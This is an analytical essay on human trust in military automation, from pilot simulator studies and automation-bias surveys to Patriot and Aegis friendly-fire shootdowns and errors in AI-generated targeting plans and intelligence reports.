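Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used conditions much closer to a fighter pilot's. They tested 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Everyone flew an F-16 simulator and used a tablet in the cockpit to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Each mission had five tracks, and participants had to attack the real targets and dismiss the decoys.

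For each track, the tablet showed a confidence score that combined the sensor data from the uncrewed aircraft. The score was an interpretation of that data, but the rules of engagement treated any score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open the data from each aircraft's sensors to check the combined score, much as AFCEA described for the F-35.

Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. According to the paper's text, the scores were right throughout one mission and wrong throughout another. In a third, the first three scores were right and the last two wrong, and in a fourth, the first three were wrong and the last two right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with right scores and 2.37 in the two that began with wrong ones.

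People also classified tracks less accurately in the missions that began badly. They could have opened the sensor data, so either they didn't open it enough or it didn't help enough to offset the wrong scores. Scielzo and Lin don't report how often people opened the data, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

They concluded that early accuracy anchors trust, because trust in the missions that changed partway through didn't differ significantly from trust in the missions that stayed the same. This is weak evidence for a plausible idea. With only 28 participants, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The mission that began well also had three right scores, while the one that began badly had two, so average trust would have been somewhat higher in the mission that began well even if people had adjusted their trust perfectly after every track. For two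 of the four missions, the paper's table and text also give different schedules of errors, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

A bigger problem with applying the result to combat is that after participants attacked or dismissed a track, a message told them what it had really been. A pilot who destroys a decoy in a war may not find out until after landing, if at all. When calculating average trust, Scielzo and Lin also gave extra weight to ratings entered close to one of these messages. The experiment therefore shows that people trust a machine less after learning that it was wrong, but not that they can discover the error from the display.

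The experiment also provides little evidence on whether pilots rely on machines differently from other people. The pilots scored higher on a questionnaire measuring inclination to trust technology, averaging 3.96 out of 5 against 3.58 for non-pilots. But they were also much older, averaging 50 years against 33, so the difference may not be due to flying.

The researchers also tried to vary workload by having fishing boats turn hostile in some missions, but they suspected that this wasn't demanding enough. In one mission, people who reported a heavier workload followed fewer recommendations, the opposite of what one would expect if busy people rely more on machines. But the first three scores in that mission were wrong, so people who distrusted them may have made more work for themselves. Both researchers worked for CAE USA, a simulation company that paid for the study and built the interface,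 so an independent replication would be useful.

### One unreliable drone among four

A pilot looking at a combined score can't easily tell which sensor caused an error. With separate drones, the pilot may be able to see which one is faulty, and it then matters whether that makes the pilot distrust the others.

Keller and Rice (2009) found in an experiment that errors by one part of a system also lowered people's trust in the parts that worked. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether this happens with fighter pilots. In their study, 13 experienced pilots flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator, monitoring four drones for errors and then choosing one to strike a ground target (Dolan 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). All four drones worked perfectly in two scenarios, and one drone was unreliable in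 each of the other four.

The fault was fairly easy to see. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides about the experiment, Mator and Piper explain that the unreliable drone lagged behind in formation before correcting itself. If the pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset.

The unreliable drone didn't significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. The pilots found it more mentally demanding to work with than the reliable drones. Lyons warned that the sample was small and that other researchers needed to repeat the work. A study of 13 pilots could have missed a modest loss of trust in the other drones.

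Keeping trust in each drone separate may not always be right, either. If one drone lags because of a damaged engine, the pilot has little reason to doubt the others, but if all four run the same faulty software, an error by one is a reason to doubt the rest. The researchers partly tested this by giving some of the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities. A pilot who was thinking about causes might have become warier of drones of the same type as the one that erred, but the differences had no significant effect on the pilots' trust. Lyons thought the scenario may not have given them enough reason to care about the types.

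The result is reassuring for pilots who can watch each drone fly, but less so for pilots looking at a fused picture if nobody tells them over the radio which sensor was wrong.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

These simulator studies are too small to show much about how training affects reliance. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had far more participants but a much simpler task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had to use the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

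After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, the person then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described in the survey as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

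In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of a change depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated this chance at 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

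That is a reasonable guess about the cause, but the curve measures how often people defer to advice, whether or not the advice is right. About half of the advice was right, so many of the changes were improvements. The drop at the end also depends on few people, because three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

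Horowitz and Kahn have more direct evidence that knowledge helps. They looked at people who had done badly during practice and counted how many of their changes corrected a wrong answer rather than spoiling a right one. The share was about half among those with little background in AI and nearly 70 percent among those with the most. The more knowledgeable people seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, not merely more suspicious.

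Most participants weren't good at the task, however. In practice, with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when tossing a coin would give 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has little reason to insist on an answer, so taking wrong advice may not be automation bias on the stricter definition. People who did better in practice stuck to their answers more often. With AI advice, those who got every practice answer wrong later changed their answers just over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right.

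### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Army officer cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 of them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main error rates come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

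| | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted, counting only rounds where it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 45.1% | 44.4% |

In general, the cadets also changed their answers only a little more than half as often as the public. The rates are 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its text, and the paper does not explain the difference.

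The main result is that the cadets followed wrong advice at a lower rate. The difference between these two groups is fairly solid, because it remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes towards it. The true difference may even be larger. A person can switch to a wrong answer only after starting with a right one, and the cadets probably started with more right answers because they were better at the task.

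The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians were equally reluctant to accept correct advice. But their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the person already agreed with it. If so, someone who started with the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

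If that is what happened, the two percentages can't be compared. If people did as well in these rounds as in practice, the cadets would already have had the right answer in 77 of every 100 rounds with right advice, and the public in 52. All of those rounds would count as aversion even though nobody had refused advice. Since the totals for the two groups are almost the same, the cadets may have refused useful corrections less often than the public. The rounds therefore need to be recounted before anyone bases a training course on the finding that military training reduces one kind of error but not the other.

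The cadets responded sensibly to the survey's description of the source. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the source was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when it was described as still in testing. The advice was equally accurate in both cases, but the cadets had no way of knowing that. The matched civilians changed their answers about equally often whichever description they read. Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets.

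Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably explain the cadets' better results, but say they can't prove it. Three years passed between the surveys, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They argue the gap matters little, because the aircraft task hadn't changed and most people still knew little about AI. But they also say some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI undoubtedly came from using tools that had appeared since the first survey. Their earlier work found that such familiarity affects how often people defer to a machine. Adjusting for familiarity helps, but a short set of survey questions may not capture what people learn from seeing a chatbot give false answers in a confident tone.

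The groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director contacted completed the survey, and those who did received a little course credit. Each person's practice score came from only five answers, so it is a weak control for skill. West Point may attract or admit people who are already good at such tasks and stubborn about their answers, in which case its training would explain less of the difference between the groups.

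Even if the training works, ten rounds with an unfamiliar adviser that is wrong half the time can't reproduce the conditions that make people complacent. A pilot may use a system for months while it is right almost every time. Pilots also have to fly, and may see the machine's answer before forming their own, whereas everyone in the survey had to commit to an answer first. The survey also tested only commission errors, so it doesn't show whether cadets would notice an aircraft that the machine had missed.

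The airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message had years of professional training. This makes it hard to assume that a cadet who resists a bad suggestion in a 12-minute survey will do the same after a thousand hours with a machine that has almost never been wrong. The pilots' example doesn't prove that training is useless, since nobody ran the same test on untrained people.

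A fairer test of military training would survey cadets and students at similarly selective American universities in the same month, and test the cadets when they arrive and again when they graduate. To learn about pilots, researchers would have to put them in a simulator with a system that stays reliable for many sessions before it fails, and record whether the pilots then open the sensor data.

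## Air-defence crews: Patriot and Aegis

Air-defence crews work in conditions that most simulator experiments leave out. Major General Michael Vane of the US Army, quoted by Breaking Defense, called the job "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Crews may watch a screen for months without having to shoot anything down, then have a minute or so to decide about one track.

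Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, and Aegis, the radar and weapons system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, have an unusually full public record of mistakes. Either system can track an aircraft, label it, recommend firing and, in a mode the crew can select, launch a missile unless somebody stops it. Between 1988 and 2024, their crews mistakenly shot down an airliner and three friendly military jets, killing 293 people.

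### The Tornado that looked like a missile

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. An RAF Board of Inquiry reconstructed what happened.

The radar had detected a real aircraft coming down to land. The computer matched the aircraft's flight path to stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, so the crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them. Engineers had made the criteria broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and limited to the threat from Iraq.

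The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but got no reply. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* leaves open whether the fault lay with the aircraft or the battery. The board found that the transponder had probably failed without the aircrew knowing, and that the battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted kind of reply.

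As with the strobes that the B-1B's crew couldn't see, the missing reply was evidence of a hostile target only if a friendly aircraft's reply would normally have got through. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that encrypted IFF had performed poorly in the war, so a missing reply was weaker evidence than a crew would normally assume.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture and could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The RAF board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could be fatal if the missile was real, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system. The board considered this crew fully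 trained, but thought they had been trained to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms.

Brookings judges that automation and the speed of the action that followed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown. That is hard to accept, because a working transponder, a link to headquarters or a short delay might have prevented it. It is also doubtful that the crew showed automation bias on the stricter definition, since none of their instruments contradicted the label. They knew that friendly aircraft were flying nearby, but their training hadn't prepared them to weigh that against what the screen showed.

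Accounts also differ on how much of the decision to fire was the crew's. Breaking Defense says Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time and fired unless a person overrode them. The board says the crew chose to fire in self-defence. The board's account deserves more weight because it investigated this particular shootdown.

### Two accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown

On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile, but published accounts differ on why it did so and what the crew did next.

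Brookings, citing a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, says the system misidentified the jet as a missile and recommended firing. The operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If so, he failed to verify the system's identification, and if the information contradicted it, he made a commission error.

In Breaking Defense's account, the Army put its launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss but left the automatic engagement mode running so that the computer could keep tracking threats. A sensor fault then produced a false report of an incoming Scud missile, and the battalion's tactical director ordered the crew to "bring your launchers to ready". He meant that they should prepare to fire, but following the order reconnected the launchers to the computer, which was still in automatic mode and launched a missile.

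On this second account, the soldiers misunderstood what their own controls would do. Because of the safeguard the Army had just introduced, they wrongly thought a person still had to authorise a launch. Nobody accepted a recommendation, so a rule telling them to examine each recommended target would not have helped.

The second account explains the launch in more detail, and the article draws on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study the 2003 incidents. That is a reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. The remedy would be better checking of targets under the first account, and crews who understand the system's modes under the second.

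### 41,000 sorties and nine missile attacks

The Army sent Patriot to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. According to Defense Science Board figures cited by Brookings, the first 30 days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and about 41,000 aircraft sorties. The board described this as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1.

With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate computer can produce a lot of false targets. Suppose it wrongly labels one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. That gives about four false targets. If it also detects all nine real attacks, and each counts as one target, then:

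share of missile labels that are right = 9 ÷ (9 + 4.1) ≈ 69%

| Illustrative false-alarm rate | False targets in 41,000 sorties | Share of missile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

With 900 missile attacks, the same computer, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, would have been right more than 99 percent of the time when it labelled something a missile. Its labels would have deserved much more trust, even though the computer was no more accurate. Crews who expected as many attacks as the Army had planned for would therefore have trusted the labels too much in the actual war, which had far fewer.

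The real record shows the same effect. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, two of which brought down allied aircraft. That is a terrible error rate per launch, even though two mistakes across 41,000 sorties is only about 1 in 20,000. The per-sortie rate also understates the risk, because many of those sorties probably never came within a Patriot battery's range.

The nine attacks involved ballistic missiles, but the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so they are the wrong comparison. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every such label in the war was wrong, however rarely the computer produced one. A crew can't work this out in a minute, but headquarters could have considered it before the war and tightened the criteria.

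### What Hawley and the Defense Science Board blamed

According to Hawley, much of Patriot's automatic engagement software came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere. Almost everything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and letting one missile through could have killed millions, so a bias towards shooting made sense. Patriot kept that bias, although it worked at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft flew. Neither Army leaders nor operators understood this, and Patriot's celebrated performance in the 1991 Gulf War gave them little reason to question the computer.

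Hawley's main concern was training. He argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system", because the crew can't tell when to intervene. People are bad at monitoring a machine that usually does the job better than they could. To intervene at the right moment, a crew needs to understand how the machine reaches its conclusions, so more automation requires more expertise. In a 2024 policy paper, Kahn and colleagues report a similar criticism, that Patriot training consisted of rote drills and gave soldiers too little practice in judgement.

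The Defense Science Board examined the two shootdowns and a third incident, in which US forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. It spread the blame more widely, criticising the IFF equipment, the poor sharing of information about the airspace, and Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The board expected simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks in future wars, and called for operators to have more oversight and control.

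Hawley's diagnosis goes further, because more oversight would help only if operators could recognise a mistake. The F/A-18 case supports him whichever account of it is correct, since the crew fired at a missile that wasn't there even after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people in control.

The Army later changed its rules so that crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. By about 2020, according to Brookings, crews could still choose automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did. The manual-only rule therefore does not protect an aircraft that the computer misclassifies as one of these missiles. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and had reported a ballistic missile before the F/A-18 shootdown, so the rule would not have covered either case.

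### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend.

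The ship's computer had recorded the sensors' measurements, so the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare them with what the crew had reported.

| | What the crew reported | What the ship's data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor |
| Altitude near the time of firing | About 7,800 feet | About 12,000 feet |
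| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder reply | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s | A code in the mode that civilian aircraft use |

The idea that the airliner was an F-14 came largely from one reported military transponder reply. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used. Fogarty's team thought the sailor operating the IFF equipment might have picked up the reply from another aircraft there, because he had left the equipment set to the airport's distance after the airliner moved away.

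Other sailors then reported that the aircraft was descending. The large screens in front of the captain showed each track's position and course but not its altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude from a smaller display and compare it with earlier readings. The captain relied on what sailors called out, and decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

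The crew did try to check. They radioed warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. A sailor looked at the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left late, and someone called out that the aircraft might be commercial. But no second person read the altitude and confirmed the trend, which would have shown that the aircraft was not descending. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate also tracking the airliner, judged that it was not a threat.

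According to Fogarty's report, Aegis measured the aircraft's climb correctly and received its civilian code. Military aircraft can reply in that mode too, so the code didn't prove what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues go further than the report when they write that Aegis identified it as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew, not the computer, decided that it was hostile. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis's data alone.

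Kahn and colleagues repeated the stronger claim in their West Point study, describing the crew as rejecting a correct identification. They cited the 2024 policy paper as their source, so the two papers don't provide independent support.

Another popular explanation is that the computer reused a track number. Vincennes and Sides were tracking the airliner under different numbers, so the network replaced the Vincennes number with the one from Sides. Later writers say the network then gave the old number to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. A sailor who called up the old number would have seen that aircraft's descent and could have mistaken it for the airliner's.

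This would explain the false reports, but in his report Fogarty attributed them to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously make information fit the situation they expect. The reused number may have contributed, but nobody has shown that the sailors who reported a descent were looking at the wrong track.

P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) treats the shootdown as a case of people trusting a computer too much, while Kahn and colleagues treat it as a case of people rejecting a correct one. Each fits part of what happened, because the crew believed a misleading transponder reply and got the altitude wrong even though the data was correct.

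The second mistake, as Fogarty describes it, is closer to what Manzey's group found, where people looked at information without taking it in. Algorithm aversion is a poor name for it, because Fogarty doesn't describe sailors who read the altitude correctly and refused to believe it. The captain didn't reject the correct altitude either, because his crew reported a false one to him.

### USS Gettysburg and the missing friendly labels

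Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The ship's picture had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for Houthi cruise missiles. The Navy heavily redacted its investigation before publishing it. The public accounts explain why the friendly label was missing, but not why the crew decided that an unknown aircraft was a missile.

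Gettysburg had three main electronic ways to recognise a friendly jet: an IFF reply, the jet's own position report over Link 16, and a matching track from Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that lets ships and aircraft share radar measurements. The ship had known problems with all three when it deployed, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence institute. It was also the strike group's air defence commander, so its air picture mattered to the other ships too.

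According to the investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the display sometimes showed old IFF replies or failed to show encrypted ones, and the computer sometimes failed to match replies with CEC tracks. Link 16 had also been unreliable for weeks, and Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours on the evening before the shootdown.

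Three missing signals look like strong evidence that a jet isn't friendly if the crew thinks the equipment works. Suppose each system misses one friendly jet in 20. If the failures are independent, all three miss the same jet only once in 8,000 times. But if a fault makes each system miss half of all friendly jets, all three miss one jet in eight, even if the failures are still independent. The crew couldn't judge what the missing signals meant without knowing whether the systems were working.

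Investigators wrote that the sailors on duty had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning. The crew also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar on the surveillance aircraft overhead was also having problems.

Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* reports that the strike group had spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official saying that the group had shot down two of each. An unidentified object approaching the carrier could easily have been another missile, but it could also have been a jet coming in to land.

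Gettysburg's crew could have called the carrier to find out whether any jets were still in the air, but the cruiser was poorly prepared for this kind of check. It hadn't taken part in planning that night's strike, and had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The carrier and Gettysburg were also giving aircrews conflicting information.

Some correct information did reach the strike group's staff. Air Force Times reports that the group's military lawyer saw friendly symbols where the picture had shown a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the staff on duty, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A faster order might not have saved the first jet. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so the order would have had to be almost immediate to prevent the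 second launch.

Investigators faulted sailors throughout the chain of command for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They blamed the captain most, concluding that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. This comes close to automation bias on the stricter definition. But information can be available somewhere on a ship without reaching the person who needs it. Sailors who didn't know about the IFF fault had less reason to doubt the picture than sailors who knew and ignored it.

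U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates failed to challenge a mistake. It makes the case look simpler by leaving out the faulty identification equipment. Better teamwork might have caught the error, but it wouldn't have corrected what the displays showed. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem extended well beyond the cruiser, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown.

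### Does doctrine explain the mistakes?

Kahn and colleagues argue in their policy paper that the Army and Navy developed different attitudes to similar systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Crews of both systems can identify targets by hand or automatically. They can have the computer pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire unless someone stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy assigned several trained sailors to identify each track, and they could do so by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army leaned towards trusting the machine and the Navy towards trusting people.

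If those attitudes explain the shootdowns, Patriot crews would mostly have accepted wrong information from the machine, and Aegis crews would mostly have rejected correct information.

| Shootdown | Expected mistake | What seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Accepting a wrong label | The crew accepted a wrong label |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Accepting a wrong label | The crew accepted one, or accidentally allowed an automatic launch |
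| Vincennes, 1988 | Rejecting correct data | The crew misreported correct data but believed a misleading transponder reply |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Rejecting correct data | The crew relied on a faulty picture |

The explanation fits the Tornado shootdown best and the Gettysburg shootdown worst, because in the latter a Navy crew made the mistake one would expect from an Army crew. Kahn and colleagues published their paper a month before the Gettysburg shootdown, so they couldn't have considered it. They also never claimed that a preference for human judgement would prevent every accident.

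Their own evidence suggests why the Navy's scepticism might not help. The 1991 Navy training manual they quote warns sailors that IFF may be faulty, but it also tells them to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come. A crew that follows this advice will treat a contact that doesn't reply correctly as hostile, whether or not it trusts the equipment. The manual can't explain the Vincennes shootdown, which happened before it was published, and it may no longer have been in use at the time of the Gettysburg shootdown decades later.

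Four shootdowns over 36 years are too few to separate the effects of doctrine from those of other differences between the cases. For example, Patriot crews were expecting ballistic missiles, while the crew of the Vincennes was fighting gunboats. There is also no public count of how often each service's crews correctly fired or held fire, so nobody can tell from these cases which approach is safer.

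Problems with identification equipment explain more of these cases than the difference between the services does. In three of the four cases, the crew drew the wrong conclusion from IFF. The crews in the Tornado and Gettysburg cases did not receive replies that they should have received, and the Vincennes crew attached a reply to the wrong aircraft. A crew could make any of these mistakes whether it tended to trust the machine or its own judgement.

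Giving people more control can also delay a ship's defence. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) argues that modern missiles don't leave enough time for the Navy's peacetime habit of requiring human permission to fire. In the paper's fictional opening scene, a destroyer's crew has less than five seconds between the call to battle stations and the impact of missiles that Aegis could have engaged automatically. The scene isn't evidence, but the Stark's crew did fail to defend their ship in 1987, and 37 sailors died. A crew couldn't call a carrier or wait for a track to turn in five seconds, so before an attack they would have to decide what the system could fire at and know whether their IFF was working.

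## AI-generated targets, plans and intelligence reports

Patriot and Aegis crews work from symbols that stand for objects a radar has detected. Military staffs now also use AI to draw up target lists, plans of attack and written intelligence reports. These give an officer a finished argument instead of a radar track. AI may also produce far more of them, far sooner, than people could.

Errors are harder to spot in an AI-written report than on a fused display, where a false track sometimes jumps, appears twice or vanishes. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, builds text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, and it can write as smoothly about a cargo that doesn't exist as about one that does. A fusion engine also estimates the error in each position, even if the pilot never sees it, while a written report has no such figure unless its author adds one.

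AI also makes sources harder to trace. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She said that bad intelligence officers failed to question where their data came from long before AI, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of what is behind an assessment. Someone who writes a report by hand also has some chance of noticing a gap, much as the airline pilots who drew their own routes began to doubt the forecast while choosing a leg.

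### A learned identity label in the F-35

Machine learning is now also used in fused displays. In early 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an F-35 had flown from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada with an AI model that identified the sources of radar signals and put its own identity label on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled signals that were new to the model, retrained it in minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight.

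A label assigned by a trained model is harder to investigate than the one that led a Patriot battery to shoot down an RAF Tornado in 2003. The RAF board could examine the Patriot's stored criteria, but a trained model's criteria are spread across a large set of numbers adjusted during training to fit examples. Investigators can test the model, but they can't simply read its criteria from those numbers.

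Its confidence can mislead too. Many models that sort signals into types give each type a score and convert the scores into probabilities. With two types, A and B:

probability of A = e^(score A) ÷ (e^(score A) + e^(score B))

Scores of 4 for type A and 1 for type B give A a probability of about 95 percent. Scores of −6 and −9 give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A signal that resembles neither type can therefore be labelled A with the same high probability as one that closely matches A. Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar signals, and Lockheed Martin may have done so.

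Quick retraining would address a weakness, given how long the F-35's mission data files have taken to test. But it leaves little time to check whether correcting one label has made another wrong. Updates to the aircraft's ordinary software have broken functions that used to work. Lockheed Martin described the AI's label as independent, but if the model uses the same receiver as the fusion engine, agreement between them partly counts one source twice. The announcement was also the manufacturer's account of its own demonstration, and it did not include a figure for how often the labels were right.

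### Three hundred plans for one problem

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI-generated plans at a laboratory in Las Vegas in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, six companies and an Air Force team wrote software to match aircraft and weapons with targets. The Air Force said that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, roughly 300 for each of about 20 problems.

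Official accounts of the quality of these plans differ. The Air Force wrote in its summary that the software's error rate was about the same as people's. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, told reporters in September 2025 that the AI was faster and produced more plans, but that not all of them were workable. He described subtle mistakes, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. After the third experiment, the Air Force published more favourable figures.

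| | Best software | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Options judged workable | 97% | 48% |
| Time taken | Up to 90% less | About 19 minutes |

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. If people's own plans are unworkable half the time, software could do as well as people and still produce many bad plans. The later figures also compare the best program with a typical human result, which favors the software. A 90 percent reduction from 19 minutes would leave about two minutes, not ten seconds, so the Air Force may have timed different things in the two experiments.

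A 97 percent success rate doesn't mean that a commander who takes the software's first choice will get a workable plan 97 times in 100. If each plan has a 3 percent chance of being unworkable, the chance of at least one bad plan among three is about 9 percent (1 − 0.97³). A set of 300 will almost certainly include at least one, and on average will include nine.

Software usually ranks its plans, and a plan that ignores a constraint often looks better because of it, so a commander is more likely to pick a bad plan from the ranking than by choosing at random. If the nine bad plans all use a nearby aircraft whose camera can't see through the cloud, they may appear ten minutes faster than any sound plan and fill the top nine places. The same error occurred with only two routes when the route planner lacked data on a radar. It is more likely in a wider search, because the computer has more chances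 to find a plan that benefits from whatever its model leaves out.

A commentator in War on the Rocks warns of a related "triage trap", in which AI determines which options a commander sees. No commander will read 300 plans during a battle, so in practice they compare only the few that the AI ranks highest.

### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a mistake by AI had nearly caused a confrontation with China (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

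Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account in detail. The US special operations headquarters for the Pacific provided intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, which an analyst at Special Operations Command entered into a chatbot. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

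The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They called off the operation after finding that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The analyst knew that the identification came from a chatbot, but people who received the report saw a format that normally means a trained analyst has weighed the sources. The report's format suggested more evidence without adding any, as happens when a track changes from "unknown" to "hostile".

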